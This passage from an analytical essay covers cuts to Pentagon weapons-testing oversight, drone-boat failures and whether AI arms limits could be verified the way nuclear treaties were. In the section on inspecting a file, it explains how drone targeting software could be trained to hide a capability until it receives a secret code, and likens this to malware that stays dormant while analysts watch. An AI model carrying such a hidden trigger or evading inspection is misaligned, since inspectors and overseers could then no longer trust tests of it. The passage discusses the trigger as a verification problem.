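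The breakdown by area in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) covers only 89 of the 126 posts that existed before the cut. The other 37 may have belonged to units that the reorganisation abolished. In the table, Hegseth's figure of 45 includes the 15 military staff, while the later 45 counts only civilians, a level the office had already reached by September 2025. Authorised civilian posts probably give the most useful comparison. They fell by 76% and then recovered to about a third of the original number.

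These figures exclude contractors. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* reports that between 100 and 200 contractors lost their work. Many came from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation that also stored the office's test data. The office's remaining staff couldn't access the data for about two months.

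The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after several years between 237 and 266. Critics differ on how many programmes it dropped. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Lawmakers press Pentagon on cuts to oversight of key missile defense programs* (2025) gives 94 out of 251, while POGO's analysis gives 99. GAO's totals imply a net fall of 92, and additions to the list and different starting dates could explain most of the differences. DOT&E removed some programmes for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing. It removed others because it decided that oversight was no longer necessary, and it's hard to know how much the staff shortage influenced those decisions.

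Fast-track programmes get the least attention. The Pentagon's middle tier of acquisition skips some of the usual steps to prototype and field weapons sooner. In February 2026 DOT&E oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such programmes, even though Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to watch more of them. These programmes fall outside the office's legal mandate, according to Military Times. DOT&E staff told auditors that the services could use the route to avoid operational and live-fire testing, but the auditors didn't report that any service had done so.

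The remaining staff each cover more programmes, sometimes in fields they don't know, such as electronic warfare. They told GAO that this raises the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortcomings. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but GAO's auditors independently judged that the cuts limit how widely and deeply the office can oversee testing.

Outsiders can now check less of this. The office's unclassified annual reports had been among the best public sources of information about which American weapons didn't work. By 31 July 2026 they had disappeared from its website, according to a letter to Hegseth from members of Congress (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). A month later, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was ending the public reports.

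Former officials disagree about the cuts to DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing-oversight office. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office*, a former senior defence official said that the services have strong test organisations of their own, and that a change in testing standards would be more worrying than a smaller office. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, said that DOT&E added value but was burdensome, and that its scope had grown enough for some trimming to make sense. But Robert Behler, who ran the office in the first Trump administration, said the cuts would keep it from meeting its obligations to Congress, CBS News reported. William LaPlante, a former head of Pentagon acquisition, argued that the people who build a weapon or manage its programme may not admit that they tested it badly.

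### Three people out of ten

A separate group in the Pentagon's AI office works on "responsible AI", the department's name for making AI systems safe and trustworthy. Its tasks include testing and evaluating systems and monitoring them in use. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, found that the group had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) highlighted this finding. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest of the posts during a restructuring.

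The council that coordinates this work across the department didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. As of April 2026, the department hadn't finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI.

GAO also asked ten parts of the department, among them the Army, the Navy and Cyber Command, about one AI project each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that seven said they would monitor the system's outputs continuously after fielding it, and three didn't know whether they would. Six had identified operational risks, and nine had at least begun to set up an oversight body. The department had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026, and the true total is probably higher, so these ten can't represent them all. The respondents answered in the summer of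 2025, months before Hegseth issued his strategy, so it can't have caused the gaps they reported.

### The V-22 and the drone boats

The best-documented American case of skipped testing is that of the V-22 Osprey, and it did not involve AI. The Osprey takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward and flies like an aeroplane. On 8 April 2000, one crashed at Marana, Arizona, during operational testing, killing all 19 Marines aboard. The pilots had descended too fast at low forward speed. One rotor sank into its own downwash and lost lift, a condition called vortex ring state, and the aircraft rolled over.

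The programme had planned 103 test conditions to explore fast descents. To save money and time, managers cut the list to 49, and pilots flew only 33, leaving out some of the most important. After the crash, the Marines kept testing. That December, another V-22 crashed after a hydraulic line burst and a software fault made the aircraft lurch each time the pilots pressed the reset button, killing four more Marines. The Pentagon then grounded the fleet, and test pilots spent years on the descents the programme had skipped. The Marines first used the V-22 in war in 2007.

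DOT&E was fully staffed at the time of the Marana crash and didn't prevent it. The services' own testers, in whom the former official expressed confidence, didn't prevent it either. DOT&E did report in November 2000 that the aircraft was not yet suitable for service, mainly because it was unreliable and hard to maintain. Responsible Statecraft's *Gutting military testing office may be the deadliest move yet* charges more broadly that the services have approved half-baked aircraft and vehicles before.

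The failures of 2025 involved autonomy software. In July, during a US Navy test off California, a software fault stopped one drone boat, and another ran into it, flew over its deck and landed in the water. A few weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat pulling it, throwing the captain into the sea. Reuters reported both accidents and attributed them to a mixture of software failure and human error. The Wall Street Journal described another exercise that May in which more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril software stopped responding to commands and sat motionless in the water. Sailors warned afterwards that lives were at risk. Anduril replied that it fails often in tests and improves its products that way.

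Anduril has a point, because the boats failed in trials, where engineers could see what went wrong. After the July collision, the Defense Innovation Unit, which had acquired the technology, paused its contract with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. V-22 pilots, by contrast, encountered the fault while carrying passengers, in conditions that earlier tests should have covered.

Replicator, the programme buying many of the boats, seems to have done worse. The Pentagon announced it in August 2023, and two years later it had delivered hundreds of drones instead of the promised thousands. The Wall Street Journal reported that, after the Pentagon chose the systems, some proved unreliable and others were too expensive or too slow to make in the numbers needed. The Pentagon also had trouble finding software that could control large groups of drones from different companies.

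### China's doubts about its own systems

China has no public counterpart to GAO or DOT&E, so failures like these would probably stay secret there. Chinese rules on testing military equipment that took effect in February 2022 call for performance tests, operational tests and checks during service, a sequence similar to the American one. Outside observers do not know how strictly the People's Liberation Army follows these rules.

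The most useful evidence is what Chinese specialists write for one another. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of journal articles on military AI that Chinese officers, engineers and academics published between 2017 and 2022. Many doubted that their systems were trustworthy enough for war. They worried about poor data, a lack of common standards and testing, and networks and sensors that an enemy could disrupt. They also pointed out that China, which last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, has little recent combat to collect data from.

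Those articles are weak evidence about current practice. They predate the large language models that armed forces now use, and specialists who want money for testing have a reason to say there is too little testing. Still, the articles make it harder to believe that American officials worry about fielding AI while China does not. If the Pentagon shortened its tests to keep up with a China it thought was reckless, it might be reacting to a rival with the same worries. The articles don't show whether Chinese commanders listen to their specialists.

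### Combat as a test range

In Ukraine, testing a weapon and using it in combat now largely overlap. Brave1, the government's defence technology agency, launched a scheme called Test in Ukraine in July 2025. A foreign company sends a weapon and remotely trains soldiers to use it, and the soldiers try it at the front and report back. Ukrainian developers get similar reports directly from the units that fly their drones.

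Combat quickly exposes faults that stop a weapon from working. In Ukraine, American drones that had performed well at home often went off course or were disabled by Russian jamming. Adam Bry, head of the drone maker Skydio, admitted in 2024 that his company's earlier model had not been very successful at the front and that American drones in general had a poor reputation there. No American test range had prepared that model for jamming on such a scale, and Skydio redesigned it.

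Front-line reports are much less informative about strikes on the wrong target. An operator sees that a drone missed a tank, but if the drone flies on without a radio link and hits a civilian's car, there may be no video and nobody on the developer's side to record the strike. Information about the petrol station strike in Zaporizhzhia comes from investigators in the country that was hit. A developer that counts only the failures reported by its own side's soldiers will therefore overestimate the software's reliability.

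The enemy adapts during a war, so a drone's success in spring is weak evidence that it will work in autumn. Neither Russia nor Ukraine is learning from their war how autonomous ships behave in a peacetime standoff, where the worst mistake would be to fire at all.

### How far rivalry explains the record

Rivalry is clearest in Replicator. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, said she wanted it to overcome China's advantage in mass, meaning its numbers of ships, missiles and troops. The two-year deadline followed from that aim and led the Pentagon to choose some products before they were ready. But testing continued and exposed the faults, and the Pentagon mostly lost time and money. That result is milder than the one in the game where both navies rush and field what they have.

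Hegseth's AI strategy also centres on the race. He uses the word repeatedly and asks officials to judge risks as if they were at war. But the strategy's 30-day period starts when a company such as Google or OpenAI releases a model, regardless of what China has fielded by then. Competition between American companies therefore sets much of the pace, even if rivalry with China is the reason for wanting to keep up.

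The link is weaker for the test office. Hegseth gave redundancy, cost and faster deployment as the reasons for his May 2025 order and named no rival. He issued it while the Pentagon was shrinking its civilian workforce overall. GAO found that the department approved about 53,200 deferred resignations and, because of a hiring freeze, hired about 59,500 fewer civilians in 2025 than in recent years. The Pentagon acknowledged to Warren that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, took part in the review behind the order.

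Money alone is a weak explanation, because $300 million is about 0.02% of the $1.5 trillion the Pentagon later requested for fiscal 2027. Greg Zacharias, who was DOT&E's chief scientist until 2021, and another former official suspected that the motive was to field Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence, very quickly, but they offered no document to prove it. If they're right, rivalry with other countries had some influence, because Golden Dome is a response to their missiles.

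Not every skipped test is the result of an arms race. In 2000 the United States had no rival close to fielding an aircraft like the V-22, but managers cut its tests because the program was over budget and behind schedule. GAO's audits don't identify any test that the Pentagon shortened because China was about to field the same system. The Pentagon's leaders have written the logic of an arms race into their AI policy. They have also weakened the offices that might resist it, at least partly for domestic reasons.

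### What delay costs

Hegseth defended the general approach in November 2025, when he announced an overhaul of how the Pentagon buys weapons. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said. In other words, the department should accept more disappointing purchases so that fewer troops go without what they need.

Troops have died while waiting for equipment. In February 2005, Marine commanders in Iraq urgently requested 1,169 armoured trucks with hulls shaped to deflect the blast of roadside bombs, which were killing more Americans there than any other weapon. The Pentagon didn't start buying such trucks in large numbers until 2007. It then moved quickly, testing them in stages while factories were already building them, and the trucks saved many lives.

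Whether to finish testing a weapon before fielding it depends on what the weapon would do in the meantime. Suppose a new defence against drones would save five soldiers a month in wartime and full testing takes six months, so that 30 soldiers would die because of the wait. If fielding it untested carries a 20% risk of a fault that kills 50 people, the expected loss is 10 lives, and an army at war should field it now. An army at peace would take the same risk without saving anyone unless war broke out during those six months. With these numbers, the chance of war in that time would have to be above one in three to justify skipping the tests.

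That reasoning favours Ukraine's approach in its own war. It gives much less support to a navy that fields untested software for a peacetime standoff, and even less if a fault in the software could start a war. The strategy asks officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", even though whether the country is at war matters most in deciding which risks to accept.

Testing may not be the main cause of delay. In June 2025 GAO found that major American weapons programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version, up from 10 in 2019. Programmes often blame delays on problems found in testing, but GAO says the tests usually reveal problems that began with unrealistic plans.

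One proposal is to test earlier and in shorter cycles. Testers would help plan a programme from the start, try out each version as engineers finish it, and use digital twins, which are detailed computer models of the weapon that engineers keep up to date. This would suit software that changes every month better than one large trial at the end. The US Government Accountability Office made 13 recommendations along these lines in December 2025, and the Pentagon agreed fully or partly with 12 of them. By mid-August 2026, the Pentagon had carried out none, according to a letter published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office.

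## What made nuclear agreements verifiable, and whether AI lacks it

Cold War rivals could check a good deal about each other's missiles from orbit or on short visits, but many writers doubt that anyone could do the same for AI. A rival checking whether a navy is keeping a promise about its frigate's software lacks the code, ship and crew that the navy uses to test it. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* says that software "leaves nothing to weigh or count". Dodge and Hochberg add that one model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon "with no inspectable change in inventory".

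The argument that nobody can check limits on AI has two premises. The first is that states could check nuclear limits because the weapons depend on large, distinctive objects that a rival can count. The second is that AI depends on no such objects.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Someone who got home by bus might have been able to walk if the buses hadn't been running. The argument needs a stronger first premise, that only countable objects could have made verification work. Testing that premise requires looking for agreements that states verified without such objects. Cases where states could count objects but failed to limit them are also relevant, because they show how much else an agreement needs.

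### What the treaties counted

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced two agreements, SALT I in 1972 and SALT II in 1979. Both relied on national technical means, which are a state's own remote monitoring systems, and neither provided for on-site inspections. Satellites could photograph missile silos and missile submarines while they were still under construction.

Missiles had not always been so easy to identify. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on missile numbers but failed to agree. The Soviet Union launched its missiles and space rockets from the same kind of above-ground pad, often with the same boosters, so the Americans wanted inspectors at both missile and space launch sites, which Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from a few well-known launch centres.

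Political scientists explain the later success in different ways. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) credit better satellites. In later work, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe give more weight to the missiles, which had begun to look different from space rockets. The two explanations are compatible, since a sharper photograph helps only if there is a difference to see. Oddly, the second explanation implies that the superpowers made their missiles easier to count when they dug silos to protect them from attack.

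Counting silos does not reveal the number of warheads, because one missile can carry several. According to a negotiating history on the Aerospace Corporation's website (2021), the SALT II framework allowed each side 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which 1,320 could carry missiles with several warheads. By putting newer missiles in its existing silos, the Soviet Union could have gone from about 1,400 land-based warheads to 6,700 or more without exceeding those limits. Later treaties came closer to counting warheads but never covered all of them.

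| Agreement | What the parties counted | What the count left out |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I and II | Silos, submarine launch tubes and, in SALT II, bombers | The number of warheads on each missile |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, down to zero | The nuclear material, which the owner could keep |
| START I, 1991 | Missiles and bombers, each with an assigned number of warheads | The number actually on board |
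| New START, 2010 | Warheads on deployed missiles, and each bomber as one warhead | Warheads in storage |

New START counted each bomber as one warhead, which was openly arbitrary. A bomber can carry 16 to 20 nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, so a fleet of 50 counted as 50 warheads but had room for 800 to 1,000. The parties accepted this because neither normally kept weapons on its bombers, so an inspector would have found none to count.

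Warheads in storage are still hard to verify. The *Menzingen Verification Experiment Report* (United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, 2023) describes a trial inspection to confirm that storage sites at military bases held no nuclear weapons. More than 50 years after SALT I, experts were still working out how to do this with radiation measurements and satellite images. The first premise is therefore true of silos and submarines, but much less true of the warheads that the agreements were ultimately about.

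### Inspectors at the factory gate

The INF (Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces) Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy about 2,700 ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Trucks carried many of these missiles and could move them at night, so satellites were no longer enough to verify compliance. The United States had been proposing on-site inspections for more than 30 years with little success, according to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993), an official American history. A 1986 agreement on military exercises had led to only five inspections in 1987. The INF Treaty allowed more than 340 in its first full year, at 130 sites on the Soviet side and 31 on the American side. Each party could also station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah.

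Verifying the ban on the SS-20 missile took special effort because the Soviet Union was converting some SS-20 bases into bases for the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. Both missiles travelled in sealed canisters, and American negotiators feared that an SS-25 canister might conceal an SS-20. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so they gave off different patterns of neutrons through the canister wall. In summer 1989 an American team took benchmark readings at a base of each kind, and its Soviet escorts confirmed them.

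According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, a missile then passed if its reading was within 50% of the benchmark. If the benchmark was 100, a reading of 140 passed, but a reading of 160 required the host to open the canister. The inspectors could also pick one canister at random to be opened, whatever its reading. They got the information they needed from the detector while learning very little about how the SS-25 worked.

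At Votkinsk the Americans planned to scan departing railcars with a machine called CargoScan to check that each missile was permitted. The machine was so complex that it arrived late. The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* recounts that Senator Jesse Helms and other opponents cited the delay as evidence that the treaty was unverifiable, though the other inspections were going well.

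New START combined most of these methods. Each side told the other how many warheads every deployed missile carried. Inspectors then picked a missile at short notice and counted its warheads. The host could cover the cones that protect the warheads, as long as the number remained evident, and inspectors could use a neutron detector to confirm that an object was not nuclear. The treaty allowed up to 18 inspections a year. The two governments exchanged about 2,000 notifications a year and a full set of data every six months, according to the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty*.

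### When the objects were not enough

This system stopped working even though the missiles were as large and distinctive as ever. Inspections paused during the COVID-19 pandemic, Russia refused to let them resume, and in February 2023 President Putin suspended the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. The United States then withheld its own data and barred Russian inspectors, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. American officials later thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024, which satellite images of the silos could not confirm or rule out.

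In September 2025 Russia offered to respect the treaty's main limits for another year, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that it sounded like a good idea, but he apparently never replied, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

The INF Treaty ended in 2019, when the United States left it after a dispute with Russia over one missile, the 9M729. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) reports that American officials found Russia had broken the treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile able to fly between 500 and 5,500 km. Russia maintained that the 9M729 could not fly more than 500 km. The blog Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2018) argued that showing the missile to American inspectors would not resolve the matter, because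 they would probably conclude that they had been right all along. The two sides would still have disagreed about what the missile could do, even though it was a large physical object that Russia could put on display.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, rather than numbers scientists had derived from seismograph readings.

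To compare the effects of the two numbers, suppose that the instruments leave 20 tremors unexplained each year, some of them secret tests. Suppose also that inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test when they visit one.

| Secret tests among the 20 tremors | Chance of catching at least one with 3 inspections | With 7 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 35% |
| 2 | 28% | 59% |
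| 5 | 60% | 92% |

Three inspections might be enough if a single secret test would change little, because a state that ran a useful series of tests would probably be caught. Even seven wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks one test could be decisive, and the arithmetic doesn't settle how much one test matters.

The negotiators didn't resolve this difference, and they also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but left out underground tests.

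A state can muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of verification, describes how this technique figured in later debates over a test ban. It was hard to say how well it would work in a given kind of rock or whether the digging would reveal the test. Opponents of a ban assumed that cheating would succeed, while supporters stressed how difficult it was and what a state would risk by trying. Both sides made technical claims, but the science did not settle which standard of verification was adequate.

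Shared technical work eventually helped. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks similar joint tests are needed for AI, but that 20 years is too long to wait for the results.

### The price of letting inspectors in

An honest state may refuse inspections because access good enough to prove compliance may also reveal weaknesses that a rival can exploit. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off. It may help explain Khrushchev's reluctance, since inspectors might have learned things that had nothing to do with bomb tests.

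In their model, one state could secretly build a weapon and the other watches it. Let λ be the chance that a secret effort succeeds within a given period, τ the chance that the watcher detects an effort that has not yet succeeded, and k the cost of trying. G is what the cheat gains from having the weapon, and S is what it loses if the agreement collapses. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future gains, cheating doesn't pay as long as

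[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Suppose S is 20, G is 70, k is 2 and λ is 20%. The right side is 12 and the left side is 4 + 16τ, so the watcher has to detect at least half of all attempts. If the weapon is easier to build and λ rises to 30%, the watcher has to detect 93% of them. Weapons that a state can build quickly, such as software, therefore need much closer watching.

Inspections raise τ, but they may also make an attack on the inspected state more likely to succeed. Suppose an agreement requires τ to be at least 50%. If the inspected state can safely tolerate openness up to 70%, the two sides can agree on any level from 50% to 70%. If its limit is 40%, they can't agree on any level, even though both would be better off with an agreement. If inspections revealed only whether the state was complying, the model implies that the two sides could always find an agreement, however tempting it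 was to cheat.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is the starkest of Coe and Vaynman's cases. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, which American officials took as proof that it was hiding something. Saddam Hussein obstructed them because he could not prove that he had no weapons without showing his enemies how to reach him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. The inspectors wanted to enter the palaces where he lived and to question an office that was responsible for both concealing weapons and protecting him.

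Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships in treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930, without any inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would hear about one. Limits on aircraft and armies would have needed inspectors, because factories could switch from airliners to bombers, for example. Britain did not want inspectors to see how little ammunition it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". If France found out, it would doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The United States worried about what Japan might learn about American defences in the Philippines.

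The INF negotiations show that the trade-off between verification and secrecy can be eased. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most secret plants. Limiting permanent monitoring to one plant, with a sensor that checked only for banned missiles, protected most secrets on both sides.

Soviet leaders also changed their minds for a political reason. They concluded that the military objected to inspection more to hide bureaucratic waste and incompetence than to protect the country. This is a problem for the theory, because Coe and Vaynman measure the trade-off largely by what officials believed about it, and those beliefs can change while the weapons stay the same. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* gives more weight to domestic politics and argues that upheavals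 such as a change of leader can make arms control possible.

### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe trace the trade-off to two properties of a technology, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the technology's military and civilian forms apart. If they look alike, inspectors need more access to detect cheating. Integration is how deeply a state has built the technology into the rest of its economy and armed forces. The more integrated the technology is, the more inspectors will learn about the state's other activities.

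They rated 24 technologies on both properties, some more than once because the technology changed over time, which gave 29 cases. Five cases fell into what they call the dead zone, where distinguishability is low and integration is high. The only important agreement in that zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system. The first four rows below follow their ratings, and the last two apply the same reasoning to different parts of AI.

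| Technology | Can an observer tell military from civilian? | What else would an inspection expose? | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silos in the 1970s | Yes, because space rockets used open pads | Little, because silos are isolated and serve one purpose | Limits that satellites could check |
| Warships in 1922 | Yes, from their heavy guns and armour | A lot, because shipyards build many kinds of vessel | Limits that spies could check |
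| Biological agents | Hardly, because a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a weapon | Trade secrets of the drug and food industries | A ban without inspections |
| Cyber tools | No, because the same program can test a network or attack it | The networks on which everything else runs | No limits on possession |
| A drone's targeting software | No, because similar software can find a tank or a lost hiker | The blind spots of every drone that uses it | No limits on possession |
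| A large training run | The data centre is visible, but the model's purpose isn't | Commercial products, research methods and intelligence work | No agreed limits |

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI as a whole to end up in the dead zone. Daley places a training cluster, thousands of linked chips at one site, somewhere between silos and biotechnology, because it is a large industrial plant that also does much unrelated work. They disagree mostly because they count different things as AI. Vaynman and Volpe's pessimistic rating looks right for a drone's software.

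A large training run is easy to detect, but it is hard to tell whether it is for military or civilian use. This matters only if an agreement limits military models but not civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman mention that the powers of the 1920s could have dealt with tanks by banning all motor vehicles, which would have been fairly easy to verify but ruinously expensive. Similarly, a cap on all large training runs would spare inspectors from having to determine each run's purpose, and its cost would depend on how much useful civilian AI it ruled out.

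Nuclear technology doesn't fit the first premise very well. An enrichment plant can use the same equipment to make fuel for a power station or the core of a bomb. States could still accept inspections under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because nuclear plants are isolated, so inspectors learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets. But they also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb, because Moscow would then have less reason to attack.

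Satellites are physical objects that other countries can track, yet the United States and the Soviet Union failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to agree on a ban on anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the United States would not let Soviet inspectors near its military satellites.

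This evidence is limited because Vaynman and Volpe rated the technologies themselves, knowing which agreements had succeeded, and each rating is either high or low. They also deliberately left out politics. The talks on anti-satellite weapons took place while relations between the superpowers collapsed and then recovered, so it's hard to say how much of the talks' failure was due to the technology.

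Biological weapons also show what can happen without verification. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat, and the Russian government did not admit the truth until 1992. Efforts to add inspections to the convention later failed, partly because of the technology and partly, as Daley notes, because of disputes over business secrets, defensive research and export controls.

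### Inspecting a file

The second premise, that AI has no large, distinctive objects, is most convincing for the software inside a weapon. Suppose two nuclear powers both want to keep their second-strike capability, so they agree that their drones will not carry software that can recognise each other's mobile missile launchers. Inspectors visit a drone base, connect a laptop to 50 drones and find the same file of model weights on each.

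The owner can replace that file as soon as the inspectors leave. With 18 inspections a year, the average gap between visits is about 20 days, and loading new software takes minutes. A country could also add warheads to its missiles between visits, but that requires crews, vehicles and cranes, and would take months across a whole force. The inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Checking it on the next visit would show whether the same file was there, but not what software the drones had carried in between.

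Fujimoto and Benz point out that no way of examining a model yet proves what it will do, so inspectors might not know what they had found. The inspectors could show the software pictures of launchers and see whether it responds, but the owner might have trained it to ignore launchers until it receives a secret code. A 12-letter code has about 95 million billion possibilities, and trying them all at a million a second would take roughly 3,000 years. Help Net Security compares such hidden behavior to malicious software that detects when analysts are watching it and stays inactive until it reaches a real target.

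An owner that complied at first could also easily break the agreement later. An image-recognition system that already identifies lorries and tanks would probably need only some extra pictures and a little more training to identify launchers.

If inspectors could copy the file, they could test it to find out which paint or netting fools it, and then hide their own country's launchers from every drone that used it. Verification and secrecy therefore conflict almost completely, because the file inspectors would need to confirm compliance is the same one the inspected country needs to keep secret.

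Daley wants engineers to design checks that reveal only whether a party is complying and let the inspected side confirm that nothing else got out. The neutron detector came close to this for the SS-25. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six narrow tasks, but Daley considers the approach unproven against a hostile government. He also warns that AI makes the problem worse, because a rival can store seemingly harmless data from today's checks and analyse them later with better models. A state that fears this will share less, which will leave its rival with more doubt and lead it to demand more access.

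People who make the second premise sometimes ask more of AI verification than nuclear verification ever achieved. New START inspectors counted warheads but did not check targets or launch orders, so they never established what a missile would do in a war. Counting is less useful for AI, however. A missile with eight warheads is dangerous whoever commands it, while a count of identical drones or files reveals little about what they can do.

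### Necessary, sufficient or helpful

Large, distinctive objects were not enough for verification. In 1964, missiles were large, but states could not tell them from space rockets. Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed even though satellites were in plain view, and inspections under New START stopped even though the silos had not changed.

These features were not strictly necessary either. Chemical weapons often rely on ingredients that ordinary factories use, yet inspectors under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention visit those factories. By 2023, they had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. Enrichment plants look the same whether their owners want electricity or bombs. Nuclear test monitors mostly listen for tremors and never see the weapon.

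Under all these agreements, it would be hard to cheat without leaving a physical trace, such as a half-built ship, a store of chemicals or a shock wave. No state has verified a limit on something that left no trace. The trace also has to appear early enough for the other parties to respond. Breakout is a party's secret or sudden move past an agreed limit, and the response window is the time between detecting it and the moment when a response would come too late. The window lasted years for a battleship, but there might be none when a party can break a limit by loading a new file onto a thousand drones.

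The argument fails as stated because it assumes that verification requires the features that made silos easy to count. Its second premise is also too broad, since developers train the largest models in buildings full of chips that use enormous amounts of power. The argument does hold for limits on what a weapon's software can do, which states cannot check with present methods. During the Cold War, states could not check stored warheads either, so they counted the launchers that the warheads needed. Large models similarly need chips, at least during training, but a trained recognition model small enough to fit on a drone needs very few.

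## Chips and data centres as something inspectors could count

Training a leading AI model takes a data centre full of chips, even though the finished model is only a file. This is the main reply to Kissinger and Allison's claim, which Fujimoto and Benz repeat, that AI is digital and doesn't need the kind of infrastructure nuclear weapons need. If the reply is right, states could verify limits on large training runs by tracking chips, much as the superpowers tracked missile launchers.

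### What a large training run needs

Engineers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations the chips carry out. A common threshold for a very large run is 10^26 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used it to decide which developers had to report to the government, and a California law still uses it to define a frontier model. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip introduced in 2022, can do about 10^15 operations a second at most, and training typically achieves about 40% of that. At this rate, a run of 10^26 operations would occupy 32,000 H100s for 90 days.

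The largest sites that hold such chips can use more electricity than San Diego, which averages about 800 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts New Carlisle, an Amazon site in Indiana that serves Anthropic, at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026. It had overtaken SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, at about 946 megawatts.

Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it draws 170 megawatts, cost $6.4 billion and has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts that at about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, which implies that Colossus 2 has the equivalent of roughly 1.2 million H100s. If each site did nothing else, Horinger could finish a run of 10^26 operations in 36 days and Colossus 2 could finish it in two and a half days.

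Few companies can make the chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) counted fewer than 20 modern chip factories at each of four leading manufacturers. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data quickly, and Huawei is short of it. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory for 2028, its chip output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

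Chips are also easier to track than the other things a developer needs. Data and algorithms take up almost no space, and electricity has too many other uses.

### An agreement to declare large runs

Daley examines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a set number of operations. Any undeclared run above that threshold would be a violation. The agreement would not cap anything, so both countries could go on developing AI, but each would get some warning of what the other was doing. National law would make companies keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips. A joint technical body would compare the records with chip inventories and ask for access if they didn't match.

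Daley assumes that both states want such warnings. A state that expects a small lead to become permanent would rather hide its progress.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the work of checking such an agreement into four questions:

- Did the declared runs happen as the owner described them?
- Do the models, data and code in those runs comply with the rules?
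- Did the declared data centres do any other large jobs?
- Does the country have large data centres that it hasn't declared?

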